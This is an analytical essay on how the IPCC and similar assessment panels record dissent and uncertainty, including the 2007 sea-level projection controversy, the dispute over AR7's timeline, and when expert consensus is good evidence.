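The IPCC's written rules allow more dissent than its reputation suggests. In Principle 10 of its governing principles, the IPCC (2013) commits itself to "all best endeavours to reach consensus". If these fail, procedural questions fall under the General Regulations of the World Meteorological Organization, which provide for votes. For reports, "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". Scientific differences go in the report itself, and differences about policy or procedure go in the record of the session.

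IPCC lead authors must record views that are scientifically valid but "cannot be reconciled with a consensus view". If significant differences of scientific opinion remain, the review editors must ensure that an annex to the report describes them. The IPCC also publishes Technical Papers, which draw on its existing reports. Footnotes in these papers can record views that governments express in the final review if the text does not adequately reflect them.

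A government that objects to a sentence therefore cannot always remove it. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea (2025), in *Aspiring to consensus*, gives four examples of recorded dissent:

- In 2007 the summary on reducing emissions stated that nuclear power could supply 18 per cent of the world's electricity in 2030, compared with 16 per cent in 2005, if carbon prices rose to as much as 50 dollars a tonne. It named safety, weapons proliferation and waste as constraints. A footnote reads: "Austria could not agree with this statement."
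- In the same summary, Tuvalu objected to the phrase "low costs". Its footnote cites the page of the full report where the cost of forest projects rises significantly once the authors take account of other uses for the land.
- In 2018 Saudi Arabia attached a statement to its acceptance of the special report on 1.5°C of warming. It objected to references to countries' climate pledges, which it said the panel had agreed to leave out when it discussed the outline.
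- The United States declared that its approval of the 2018 summary did not mean that it endorsed all the findings. It also complained that authors had substantially revised parts of the report after the last full review.

Skea gives no total, so these cases show that governments use the rule but not how often. Some are more informative than others. Tuvalu gave a reason that anyone can check against the evidence, but Austria gave none in its footnote. The two statements from 2018 are mainly about the panel's mandate and procedures and would not help a minister judge the science.

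All four objections came from governments. Principle 10 applies to meetings at which governments decide, so a scientist who disagrees with a chapter cannot invoke it. The scientist has to persuade the lead authors that the view is valid, and even then the lead authors need not identify anyone who holds it. The glacier case shows that authors could fail to record an objection even when a reviewer supplied the references.

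Delegates can also settle a dispute over words with an explanatory footnote. One in the sixth assessment defines "unabated" use of fossil fuels by what it excludes, such as a power plant that captures at least 90 per cent of its carbon dioxide. Another explains that the term "nature-based solutions" is debated because it might give the impression that nature alone can solve climate change. Unlike Austria's footnote, it tells readers in a sentence or two what the disagreement is about.

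Governments can also disagree about how to record their disagreements. At a meeting in Lima in October 2025, the panel tried to approve the reports of its two previous sessions. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025), Saudi Arabia rejected one of them because it contained expressions such as "general support". France complained that it was hard to tell who had expressed which opinion. Germany, Belgium and Chile also wanted the reports to name countries, which Saudi Arabia opposed. The panel postponed both reports. Under Principle 10, differences over policy and procedure belong in these reports, so a government can delay the record of its own objection by withholding consent.

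### Calibrated language

For uncertainty, IPCC authors use calibrated language, meaning fixed words for confidence and likelihood. Under the guidance for the fifth and sixth assessments, they rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. From these ratings they judge their confidence in the finding on five levels, from very low to very high. Confidence rises with both evidence and agreement, but no formula converts one into the other. If the authors can also estimate a probability, they express it on a separate scale of likelihood:

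| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Skea gives examples of both from the sixth assessment. It stated with high confidence that finance was moving only slowly into line with the goals of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. This was a judgement about the present and had no probability attached. The assessment also found that warming was "likely" to exceed 1.5°C this century under the pledges countries had made before the Glasgow climate summit of 2021, meaning a probability of at least 66 per cent. The terms can be hard to follow when several are combined. The fifth assessment judged emissions under earlier pledges to be inconsistent with low-cost paths that were "at least about as likely as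 not to limit warming to below 2°C", which Skea calls an over-enthusiastic use of the language.

Agreed wording can become firmer from one report to the next as evidence accumulates. In 1995 the IPCC wrote that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence on global climate". By 2007 it had very high confidence that the net effect of human activities had been warming, and the sixth assessment called human influence on warming unequivocal.

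The labels are less informative where experts remain divided. Suppose authors review twelve studies of how much world harvests would fall after a nuclear war that produced a given amount of smoke. Six studies assume that the smoke rises into the stratosphere and stays there for years, and they all find a fall of more than 50 per cent. The other six assume that rain soon washes most of the smoke out, and they all find a fall of less than 10 per cent. The authors might rate the evidence as medium and the agreement as low, and report low confidence in any estimate of the loss.

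Now suppose that the twelve results are spread evenly between 5 and 60 per cent because each team used a different crop model. The ratings could be the same as in the first case, where a single question divides two camps and research on smoke from large fires could help answer it. Here there are no camps, and the research would have to be about crops. A government that read only "low agreement" would not know who disagreed or why, and could easily pay for the wrong research. The authors could explain the difference in the chapter, as the rules on disparate views require, but a short summary may keep only the label.

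The InterAcademy Council found other weaknesses in the scales that authors used in 2007. The working group on physical science relied mainly on likelihood. The one on impacts relied on confidence, which was then defined as odds, so "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being right. The one on reducing emissions used only ratings of evidence and agreement. Readers could not easily compare conclusions across the three reports. A panel covering eight catastrophic risks would have the same problem if its volcanologists and AI researchers chose different scales.

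Some of the categories also overlapped. An event with a probability of 55 per cent was both "more likely than not" and "about as likely as not". The Council questioned what the confidence scale added to the likelihood scale, using the example of a pair of dice. A person can have very high confidence that throwing two sixes is extremely unlikely, but it is enough to say that it is extremely unlikely. The Council also cited research showing that people interpret words such as "likely" in different ways.

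Its most serious criticism was that authors had attached high confidence to vague statements. One summary assigned very high confidence to the claim that nearly all European regions would suffer from some future impacts of climate change, which hardly any evidence could refute. Another passage gave high confidence to the finding that harvests from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall "by up to 50%" by 2020. Critics had questioned that finding because it rested on a few unpublished studies, and the words "could" and "up to" made it almost impossible to disprove. Governments also agree more easily on vague wording, so a vague sentence can both win approval and receive a high confidence rating.

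### What changed after the 2010 review

The InterAcademy Council considered the IPCC's process successful overall and did not recommend giving up consensus. Several of its proposals would have made disagreement more visible. It said authors should document that they had considered the full range of thoughtful views, even those that did not appear in the report. Review editors should use their authority more fully and summarize in writing the most significant issues reviewers raised. All working groups should rate evidence and agreement, and give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes supported by sufficient evidence.

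Skea lists four sets of reforms that followed: new procedures (including one for correcting errors), changes in governance and management, a conflict-of-interest policy, and a communications strategy. New guidance on uncertainty removed the odds from the confidence scale and based confidence on evidence and agreement. Under the procedures as amended in 2013, governments also submit written comments on a summary before the session that approves it, as the Council had recommended.

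Under the IPCC's procedure for errors, if the authors, independent reviewers and the working group's leaders cannot agree on a correction, the IPCC publishes a "Contested Erratum", which reports the claimed error and explains that it could not settle the matter. The procedure covers only errors of fact or accuracy, not disputes over the authors' interpretation of the evidence.

Governments kept line-by-line approval, although the Council had suggested adopting text section by section, which would be faster and leave less room for political interference. The leaders of each working group still select the review editors, although the Council had pointed out that a review is not truly independent if the people responsible for a report choose who oversees its review. At the US National Research Council, by contrast, a separate committee of about 30 academy members oversees reviews. The IPCC is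 supposed to re-examine its principles at least every five years, but in March 2026 it postponed the latest review to future sessions, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok* (2026).

### Biodiversity, ozone and the Global Environment Outlook

The biodiversity panel, IPBES, follows the IPCC closely. Governments approve its Summaries for Policymakers line by line and accept the chapters as a whole. Its confidence labels are more informative about disagreement, though. IPBES authors call a finding "unresolved" if several independent studies exist but their conclusions conflict, and "inconclusive" if there is too little evidence to judge. On the IPCC's scale, both findings might receive low confidence. A minister who reads "unresolved" at least learns that the studies conflict, although the label does not explain why.

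Scientists have more control over the assessments for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Three panels, on atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics, report to the treaty's members at least every four years. Experts write the summaries as well as the chapters, and governments do not approve them line by line. Governments negotiate how to respond to the findings afterwards, in separate meetings. The technology panel works by consensus, but its terms of reference require its reports to reflect minority views appropriately.

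The ozone panels show that governments can act on a scientific assessment without editing it. They are only a partial model for catastrophic risks, because they serve a treaty with binding targets and advise on a limited group of chemicals. They also tend to deal with specific questions, such as whether a substitute is available for a particular use. Governments might find it harder to accept unedited findings on nuclear weapons, for which the nuclear powers recognise no comparable treaty obligations.

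UNEP has published its Global Environment Outlook both with and without a summary approved by governments. Governments approved the summary of the sixth edition in 2019, but failed to agree on the summary of the seventh when they met in Nairobi in October 2025 to approve it. The United States, Saudi Arabia and Russia were among the countries that objected, and fossil fuels were one of the main points of dispute. UNEP published the full report that December without an approved summary.

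The authors' findings were thus available in full, and no delegate had weakened them. But ministers had no short version that their own governments had approved, and a government that disliked the findings could more easily disown them. A panel on catastrophic risks could adopt a rule that lets the authors publish their own summary whenever governments fail to agree. Delegates would then gain less by blocking the text. Under the IPCC's procedures, the working group must approve a summary, and the authors may not issue their own instead.

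### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Since January 2024, IPCC governments have been unable to agree on when the three main reports of the seventh assessment should appear. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three by 2028 (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). The reports could then inform the second global stocktake, a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at a climate summit late that year. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted this schedule, arguing that more time would protect scientific rigour, make the reviews less burdensome and allow wider participation.

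The argument about time has some merit. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, notes that the IPCC selected the authors only in August 2025 and that the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, less than three years later. The argument about participation is less convincing, since the least developed countries favour the earlier dates despite having some of the smallest scientific establishments. Both camps have presented their position as a way to include developing countries.

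A meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 reduced seven proposed timetables to four:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Reducing emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Under every option, only the physical science report would appear before the technical phase ended. Options 1 and 4 would deliver all three reports before the summit. The delegates could not choose an option, and Skea suspended the session. It was the sixth meeting in a row to end without a timetable, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), and this time the governments had not agreed on a budget either. Varadhan (2026), in *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review timeline*, reported that countries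 might have to plan the next phase of climate action without an agreed assessment of questions such as whether some warming can be reversed.

The governments resumed the session online in December. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that they agreed on a budget for 2027 early on 4 December and deferred the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC announced that work on all its planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the working group on physical science, called the announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would continue under very difficult conditions. Skea had said in April that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted a later date have largely got the delay they wanted without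 persuading the others.

The panel might have been able to settle the publication date by a vote. Principle 10 allows a vote on procedural questions if consensus proves impossible, and a publication date looks procedural, but the panel has kept trying to reach consensus. In Lima it also sought consensus on a smaller matter, the forecast budgets. The IPCC's legal officer advised that the panel could take note of the budgets without consensus, since its financial procedures already required it to do so, but the delegates kept negotiating until they had a footnote that everyone could accept. The reluctance to vote is understandable, because outvoted governments might stop cooperating or paying. But it gives a determined minority more power than the written rules do, and a new panel could develop the same habit even if it adopted a 90 per cent rule.

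In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and IPBES. The IPCC counts every country that belongs to the UN or the World Meteorological Organization as a member, so in practice withdrawal means that the United States stops taking part and contributing money. American scientists can still become authors, because observer organisations may nominate them. Before the withdrawal, the panel had already noted in Lima that voluntary contributions were falling at an accelerating rate.

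Consensus at the IPCC has never required every member to be present, and only 89 of its 195 member countries sent representatives to Lima. Without an American delegation, the other governments may find some sentences easier to approve, but the United States will be under less pressure to accept a summary its officials did not help negotiate.

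## What consensus reports have left out

When authors can leave out whatever they disagree about, they usually keep the well-understood outcomes. They are most likely to omit an outcome that is unlikely, poorly understood and very damaging. The best-documented example is the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise global sea level by about five metres.

An ice sheet affects sea level in two ways. Snowfall adds ice at the surface and melting removes it, and by the early 2000s models could calculate this balance reasonably well. Ice also flows into the sea through glaciers, and floating ice shelves at the coast hold these glaciers back. In early 2002 a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf, on the Antarctic Peninsula, disintegrated in about five weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. Ice-sheet models of the time couldn't reproduce the collapse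 or its effect on the glaciers.

### Eighteen to 59 centimetres

The summary of the IPCC's 2007 report on the physical science projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s. The lower figure came from the scenario with the least warming and the upper one from the scenario with the most. Stefan Rahmstorf, an ocean scientist who belonged to the German delegation at the approval session, took the figures apart in RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists. For the warmest scenario, the best estimates were:

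| Source of sea-level rise | Centimetres |
|---|---|
| Expansion of warming seawater | 28 |
| Mountain glaciers | 12 |
| Snowfall and melting on the two large ice sheets | −3 |
| Faster flow of ice into the sea | 3 |
| Total | 40 |

In the sea-level projections of the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), the ice sheets contributed nothing on balance. This assumes that faster ice flow would keep raising the sea at its 1993–2003 rate for the rest of the century. The chapter on projections also gave two alternatives. If the recent acceleration was temporary, the rise would be 2 centimetres smaller. If ice flow increased with temperature, the upper limits would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher. The report stressed that the likelihood of the three assumptions could not be judged, yet only the constant rate went into the summary's table. The text below the table mentioned the extra 10 to 20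 centimetres and added that larger values "cannot be excluded".

Many journalists reported the table without the text. The upper limit in the IPCC's 2001 report had been 88 centimetres, so a limit of 59 looked like good news. Rahmstorf showed that nearly all of the difference came from changes in method. Leaving out the 18 centimetres that the 2001 report had included for uncertainty about ice on land lowered its limit to 70. Ending the calculation in 2095 instead of 2100 lowered it to 65, and using a 90 per cent range instead of a 95 per cent range took off another 3. Calculated the same way, the limit had moved from about 62 centimetres to 59.

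The German delegation had proposed removing the ice-flow estimate from the table and discussing it only in the text, so that readers could see what the range covered. Rahmstorf writes that the proposal found no support, and that the authors rejected it partly because they could not recalculate the numbers quickly. The delegation also failed to get the summary to mention that the models underestimated past sea-level rise, giving 1.2 millimetres a year for 1961 to 2003 when measurements showed 1.8. Line-by-line approval can make a summary vaguer, but in this case a government asked for more candour about uncertainty and the authors refused.

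### How the omission came about

The 2007 authors had other options. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, identify at least four:

1. Use the existing ice-sheet models and explain their defects.
2. Present several simpler estimates and discuss how credible each one is.
3. Describe the projected rise as a probable lower bound.
4. Calculate what the models could handle and assume that ice flow stays roughly constant.

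The authors considered the second and third options and chose the fourth. They decided against the second partly because the simpler estimates were only just appearing and had not gone through peer review.

*The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) uses interviews and IPCC documents to reconstruct the decision. In 2001 the IPCC's authors had judged that West Antarctica would be stable until 2100, and had given a highly uncertain upper limit for how fast it could lose ice after that. Observations then showed parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than the models allowed. The 2007 authors no longer trusted the old estimate and could not agree on a new one, so they gave none for this century or later. They told the interviewers that the new data were the main reason. O'Reilly and colleagues add that new writing teams and a new chapter structure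 made the uncertainty harder to deal with.

None of the people interviewed mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, which complicates the usual account of a majority silencing a worried minority. The authors seem to have treated their disagreement as a reason to give no number, although nothing obliged them to. The same assessment presented the full spread of diverging estimates of climate sensitivity, the amount of warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually causes. The IPCC's working group on impacts even gave a figure for the ice, with medium confidence that warming of 1 to 4°C would melt at least part of Greenland's ice, and possibly West Antarctica's, and raise the sea by 4 to 6 metres or more over centuries to millennia.

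*Assessing Assessments* (O'Reilly, 2009) reports that many people involved thought it brave to leave the ice out, while others called it a serious error. The first view has some merit, since a figure without a sound basis would have looked more reliable than it was. But a table with no figure for accelerating ice was also misleading. The climate scientist Judith Curry, who often criticises the IPCC for overconfidence, would have included every plausible scenario, even rough calculations, and described in words how likely each was. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, she also faults the 2007 report for not explaining clearly why its assessment of the ice differed from the one in 2001.

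### The dispute in *Science*

Michael Oppenheimer, a lead author of several IPCC reports, made this omission central to a wider criticism. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argue that consensus mattered most while governments still doubted the basic science. Once governments accepted the science, a full account of the uncertainty became more important. A consensus report draws attention to the expected outcome, and its numbers then become fixed in policymakers' minds.

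They give other examples besides sea level. In passages that Grist reprinted, they point out that the models behind the IPCC's warming projections left out carbon stored in frozen ground, and that most models of the cost of cutting emissions left out the technical progress that climate policy might bring about. They also discuss the ozone layer. From 1974, scientists projected its depletion with models of reactions between gases. Most researchers had dismissed certain reactions involving particles, and nearly all of the models omitted them. In 1985 other scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, and the omitted reactions turned out to explain it.

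Oppenheimer and colleagues wanted the IPCC to draw on observations of the past and on expert elicitation where models failed. They also suggested short reports on single dangers, written by small groups, "perhaps even by competing teams of experts". They thought one full consensus assessment a decade might be enough.

Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the 2007 report, and four other IPCC authors replied in *A closer look at the IPCC report* that the article was misleading (Solomon, Alley and colleagues, 2008). According to Skeptical Science's summary, they argued that the IPCC had stated there was no consensus on how much rapid ice loss could add to sea level. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008) answered in *Response* that a qualification in the text does not make up for numbers in a prominent table.

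Solomon was right that the summary included the warning, but the press coverage supports Oppenheimer's view that it had little effect. In an interview with Peck (2007), Oppenheimer said that reporters and officials saw the range and took it for the full story. He said that consensus tends to leave out what people disagree about, which is "maybe the most important thing of all". Peck asked whether opponents of climate policy would exploit a franker account of uncertainty. Oppenheimer fully expected them to, but thought the subject was mature enough to withstand it.

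### From 59 centimetres to two metres

Other experts soon went further than the IPCC had. RealClimate (2010) lists four broad assessments published after the 2007 report, including one by a Dutch commission on flood defences. All four concluded that the sea could rise by more than a metre by 2100. The IPCC's own figures then changed as follows, although the reports use different scenarios and starting dates:

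| IPCC report | Top of the main range | Treatment of rapid Antarctic ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 88 cm by 2100 | Judged very unlikely this century and not counted |
| 2007 | 59 cm by the 2090s | No upper limit; larger values "cannot be excluded" |
| 2013 | 98 cm by 2100 | Could add several tenths of a metre |
| 2019 | 110 cm by 2100 | More Antarctic ice loss in the main range, but no collapsing ice cliffs |
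| 2021 | 101 cm by 2100 | A separate outcome approaching 2 metres |

In 2021 the IPCC gave a "likely" range of 63 to 101 centimetres for sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out, and treated this as a "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcome. Planners could now see a number for the extreme case without mistaking it for the main projection.

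The extreme case depends partly on a hypothesis called marine ice cliff instability. If a floating ice shelf breaks up, it can expose a cliff of ice at the edge of the ice sheet. A tall enough cliff would collapse under its own weight and expose another behind it, so the retreat would sustain itself. In 2016 Robert DeConto and David Pollard published a model that included this process. In it, Antarctica alone could add more than a metre to sea level by 2100 if emissions stayed high.

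Kopp, DeConto and colleagues (2017), in *Evolving Understanding of Antarctic Ice-Sheet Physics and Ambiguity in Probabilistic Sea-Level Projections*, worked out what this would mean for sea level as a whole. In one version of the calculation, in a preprint of the paper, cliffs collapse at a relatively slow rate of 1 kilometre a year. The central estimates are:

| Year | Moderate emissions | High emissions |
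|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 19 cm | 23 cm |
| 2100 | 64 cm | 109 cm |
| 2200 | 180 cm | 621 cm |

The two columns hardly differ until mid-century. Kopp and colleagues also found that the present retreat of Antarctic ice has little correlation with changes late in the century, because the two have different causes. Several more decades of measurements might therefore do little to settle the dispute.

Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability*, point out that every earlier projection with collapsing cliffs came from a single model with a simple formula for the process. They ran several models of Thwaites Glacier, one of the largest in West Antarctica, and in all of them the glacier retreated no further this century. When they forced the modelled glacier back into a deeper basin, where its cliff would be taller,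 the ice thinned and sped up, which slowed the breaking of the cliff and stabilised it.

These results weaken the most alarming projection, but West Antarctica is still at risk. They concern one glacier, which could still retreat in another way because the bed beneath it slopes downwards inland. "We're not saying that we're safe," Morlighem said in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *'Worst-case' disaster for Antarctic ice looks less likely, study finds*, and he still expects the ice sheet to disappear eventually. The IPCC kept collapsing cliffs out of its main range in 2021, so it can revise the extreme case separately. If it had included them, it might now have to lower the main range.

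### Erring on the side of least drama

The three researchers behind the interview study and the historian Keynyn Brysse proposed a general explanation for cases like the 2007 omission. They argue that scientists demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for an undramatic one, so their mistakes tend towards understatement. The four researchers call this "erring on the side of least drama".

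Their evidence comes mainly from comparing IPCC projections with later measurements. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than in any of the models assessed in 2007. Frozen ground holds about 1,700 billion tonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the atmosphere, and none of the IPCC's projections had allowed for its release.

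Brysse and colleagues also interviewed scientists. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that IPCC scientists' best guesses were often worse than the figures they published. Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, thought every report had given too little emphasis to the more extreme possibilities.

They propose several causes:

- **Scientific values.** Scientists admire restraint and distrust emotion, and a catastrophic result provokes emotion. In the 1980s some geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs partly because it seemed too spectacular, although no industry or government had a stake in the question.
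- **Statistical convention.** The usual standard limits false alarms to 5 per cent of the cases in which there is no effect. It sets no such limit on missed effects, and a study with few data may miss a real one half the time.
- **Outside attack.** Critics of climate science accuse researchers of alarmism, which pushes them in the same direction as their own values.
- **Group work.** Brysse and colleagues suspect that the tendency is stronger when scientists write an assessment together than when they publish alone.

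A later opinion article in Common Dreams (2019) attributes underestimation partly to "univocality", the felt need to speak with one voice. The Antarctic interviews give this only weak support. None of the authors recalled such pressure, although people do not always notice the pressures they work under.

The hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Several of the comparisons that Brysse and colleagues cite rely on the same sea-level record, so they count for less than independent tests would. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they cover a small share of all climate projections. Some of the errors also have a simpler explanation. A model that omits a process that raises sea level will underestimate the rise, whether or not the scientists using it are cautious. The 2007 decision is better evidence of caution, because the authors had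 several options and chose one of the less alarming ones. But the three people who studied that decision most closely, including Oppenheimer, also helped propose the hypothesis.

There are counterexamples too. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, projected more warming and faster sea level rise than occurred. Its 2007 statement about hurricanes was slightly stronger than the view published in 2010 by ten experts with a wide range of opinions. The false date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers and the poorly supported warning about African harvests both erred on the side of more drama, and both came from the group on impacts. Brysse and colleagues drew most of their evidence from the group on physical science. The direction of error may therefore depend on who is writing and what they study.

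A false alarm can also make scientists more cautious afterwards. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring. They had measured high levels of a chlorine compound that destroys ozone, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole formed. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, although the warning had been reasonable. A spokesman said the agency would put out no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Severe ozone loss did occur over the Arctic in 2011.

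### Climate Endgame

In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues extended the argument from sea level to the survival of societies. They called for research into whether climate change could lead to worldwide societal collapse or human extinction, and for an IPCC special report on the subject. The paper defines global catastrophic risk as the probability of losing a quarter of the world's population together with severe disruption of vital systems such as food supply, a lower threshold than the collapse of civilisation. Kemp and colleagues wanted researchers to study how famine, disease, conflict and extreme weather might combine, and argued that warming of 3°C or more was understudied relative to its likelihood.

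Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that extreme scenarios were already over-represented. Thousands of studies, and much of the IPCC's own work, used scenarios in which emissions grow far more than now seems plausible. They worried that more research of this kind would distort the picture further. Kemp and colleagues answered that the worst cases were still neglected, and that severe warming could follow from lower emissions if the climate proved more sensitive than expected.

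The two sides were partly counting different kinds of studies. A study that estimates wheat yields under very high emissions uses an extreme scenario, but it does not examine whether failed harvests would bring down governments. The literature can therefore contain too many studies of extreme emissions scenarios and too few of societal collapse. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie have a strong point about emissions, because an assessment that treats an implausible scenario as the expected one exaggerates the danger. But their point does not answer the complaint that hardly anyone has studied how warming might lead to collapse.

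Benjamin Preston, a RAND researcher and coordinating lead author of the two most recent IPCC assessments, supports that complaint in Modern Diplomacy's *IPCC's Next Assessment Needs to Tackle the Complexities of Catastrophic Risk*. He writes that the sixth assessment runs to more than 10,000 pages but seldom uses the words "catastrophic" or "existential" and defines neither kind of risk. One reason may be that calling something a catastrophe is partly a value judgement. He also thinks authors may be holding back, since thousands of published studies use such terms and the assessment filters them out. He asks for agreed criteria in the seventh assessment, more attention to high warming, and an account of the steps by which damage could become catastrophic.

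### What the seventh assessment plans

The seventh assessment will partly address this. For the first time, the report on physical science will have a chapter on abrupt changes and tipping points, which are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system reorganises, often irreversibly. The chapter's title referred to "high impact events" in the draft outline (IPCC, 2025), but the agreed title refers to "low-likelihood high impact events" (IPCC, *Chapter Outlines of the Working Group I Contribution*, 2026).

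Scientists have since objected to the added words. In November 2025 the IPCC and the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP), which coordinates international climate research, held a workshop in Paris for experts, including some of the new chapter's authors. The sixth assessment had defined "low-likelihood" outcomes as those whose probability is low "or not well known". WCRP and IPCC's *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026) reports that participants agreed the term gives the false impression that the IPCC has assessed the probability and found it low. They proposed "high impact potential" for events whose probability is not well known but whose effects would be severe over large areas.

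The old label covers both events that experts consider unlikely and events they cannot judge. The work of Morlighem and colleagues gives some support for applying "low" to rapid cliff collapse at Thwaites this century, but nothing supports applying it to a process that nobody has modelled properly. The new term would avoid that mistake, but a report would still have to say which kind of event it is describing.

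Participants also recommended diagrams that compare risks with and without tipping points, and storylines, which describe how an event and its consequences could unfold but give no probability. The IPCC has not endorsed these proposals. Authors submitted preliminary chapter drafts in February 2026, according to the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026), but governments have not yet agreed on a publication date for the report.

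The new chapter covers changes in the climate system and their climatic consequences, while famine and conflict fall to the working group on impacts, so it will not be the assessment of catastrophe that Kemp and colleagues asked for. The only special report planned for this cycle is about cities.

### A panel that deals only in extremes

In 2007 the IPCC could leave West Antarctica out of its projections and still give governments a useful estimate of sea-level rise, because most of the expected rise came from well-understood processes. Bressler and Alstott's panel would have less settled knowledge to rely on. If its authors left out whatever they disagreed about, the report on asteroids would be nearly complete, but the one on engineered pandemics might contain little beyond the falling cost of laboratory equipment.

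Readers may also take an omission as reassurance, as many did with the 59 centimetres. A panel that cannot agree on the probability of a catastrophe would do better to state the disagreement where the number would have gone. The 2007 table could have had a row for accelerating ice flow with the words "no agreed estimate; could add 20 centimetres or more". Most of that was already in the text below the table.

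A specialised panel could also err in the opposite direction, by overstating extreme risks. IPCC authors come from fields where a false alarm can damage a career. People who volunteer to write about the end of civilisation may already think it fairly likely, and their panel would matter more if they were right. Such a panel might have put two metres of sea-level rise in its headline while the cliff hypothesis still depended on one model. To guard against this, the panel could report how many independent models or research groups support each extreme result, and what finding would lead it to withdraw that result.

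It would be hard to tell which way the panel was erring. Brysse and colleagues could compare the IPCC's projections with measurements because the sea rises a little every year. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction this way, so the panel would also need to make shorter-term forecasts, such as how many laboratories will be able to build a virus from scratch in five years. Even these would be an imperfect test, because two sets of assumptions can give almost the same results for decades and then differ greatly, as the Antarctic calculations do by metres of sea-level rise.

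## When agreement among experts is evidence

A panel that publishes its disagreements gives up something useful. Ministers and voters cannot check a model of an ice sheet or a virus, so they look at whether the people who can check it agree. The habit is an old one. The Roman physician Galen thought that philosophers lacked knowledge because, unlike mathematicians, they could not reach consensus, as Miller recalls in *When is consensus knowledge based?*. The argument behind it has two premises and a conclusion:

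1. Experts who judge independently and are usually right seldom agree on a falsehood.
2. Laypeople cannot judge the technical evidence themselves.
3. Agreement among experts is therefore the best guide that laypeople have.

### Independent judgements

The first premise has a mathematical basis in the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem applies to a group that answers a yes-or-no question by majority vote, where each member has the same chance of being right and one member's mistake does not make another's more likely. Adding members makes the majority more reliable if each member is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is right less than half the time.

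| Number of experts | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% |

Full agreement is stronger evidence than a bare majority. Suppose ten independent experts, each right 70 per cent of the time, all answer yes. If yes is correct, the chance of this is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 per cent. If yes is wrong, the chance is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. Their agreement is therefore about 4,800 times more likely if they are right than if they are wrong.

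Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that nine of the ten simply repeated the opinion of the tenth. In that case they would all say yes whenever the tenth did, and the tenth is wrong 30 per cent of the time. The ratio becomes

(0.01 × 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.7¹⁰) / (0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.3¹⁰) ≈ 12.

If the chance of copying is 10 per cent, the ratio falls to about 3. Asking a single expert would give 2.3.

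Experts who do not copy one another may still fail to reach their views independently. They may all rely on the same data, have learned the same methods from the same teachers, or fear for their careers if they disagree. Early in the twentieth century the physicist René Blondlot announced a new form of radiation, N-rays, and several other French physicists reported observing it, although it does not exist. Dellsén, in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, suggests that Blondlot's standing in French science explains why his colleagues went along.

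Experts can also arrive at the same mistake for unrelated reasons. Miller's example is stomach ulcers, which doctors blamed on excess acid for about thirty years from the mid-1950s. A prominent researcher had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies had little reason to support a theory that would replace years of antacids with one course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics to show that the consensus was wrong. He and his colleague Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize.

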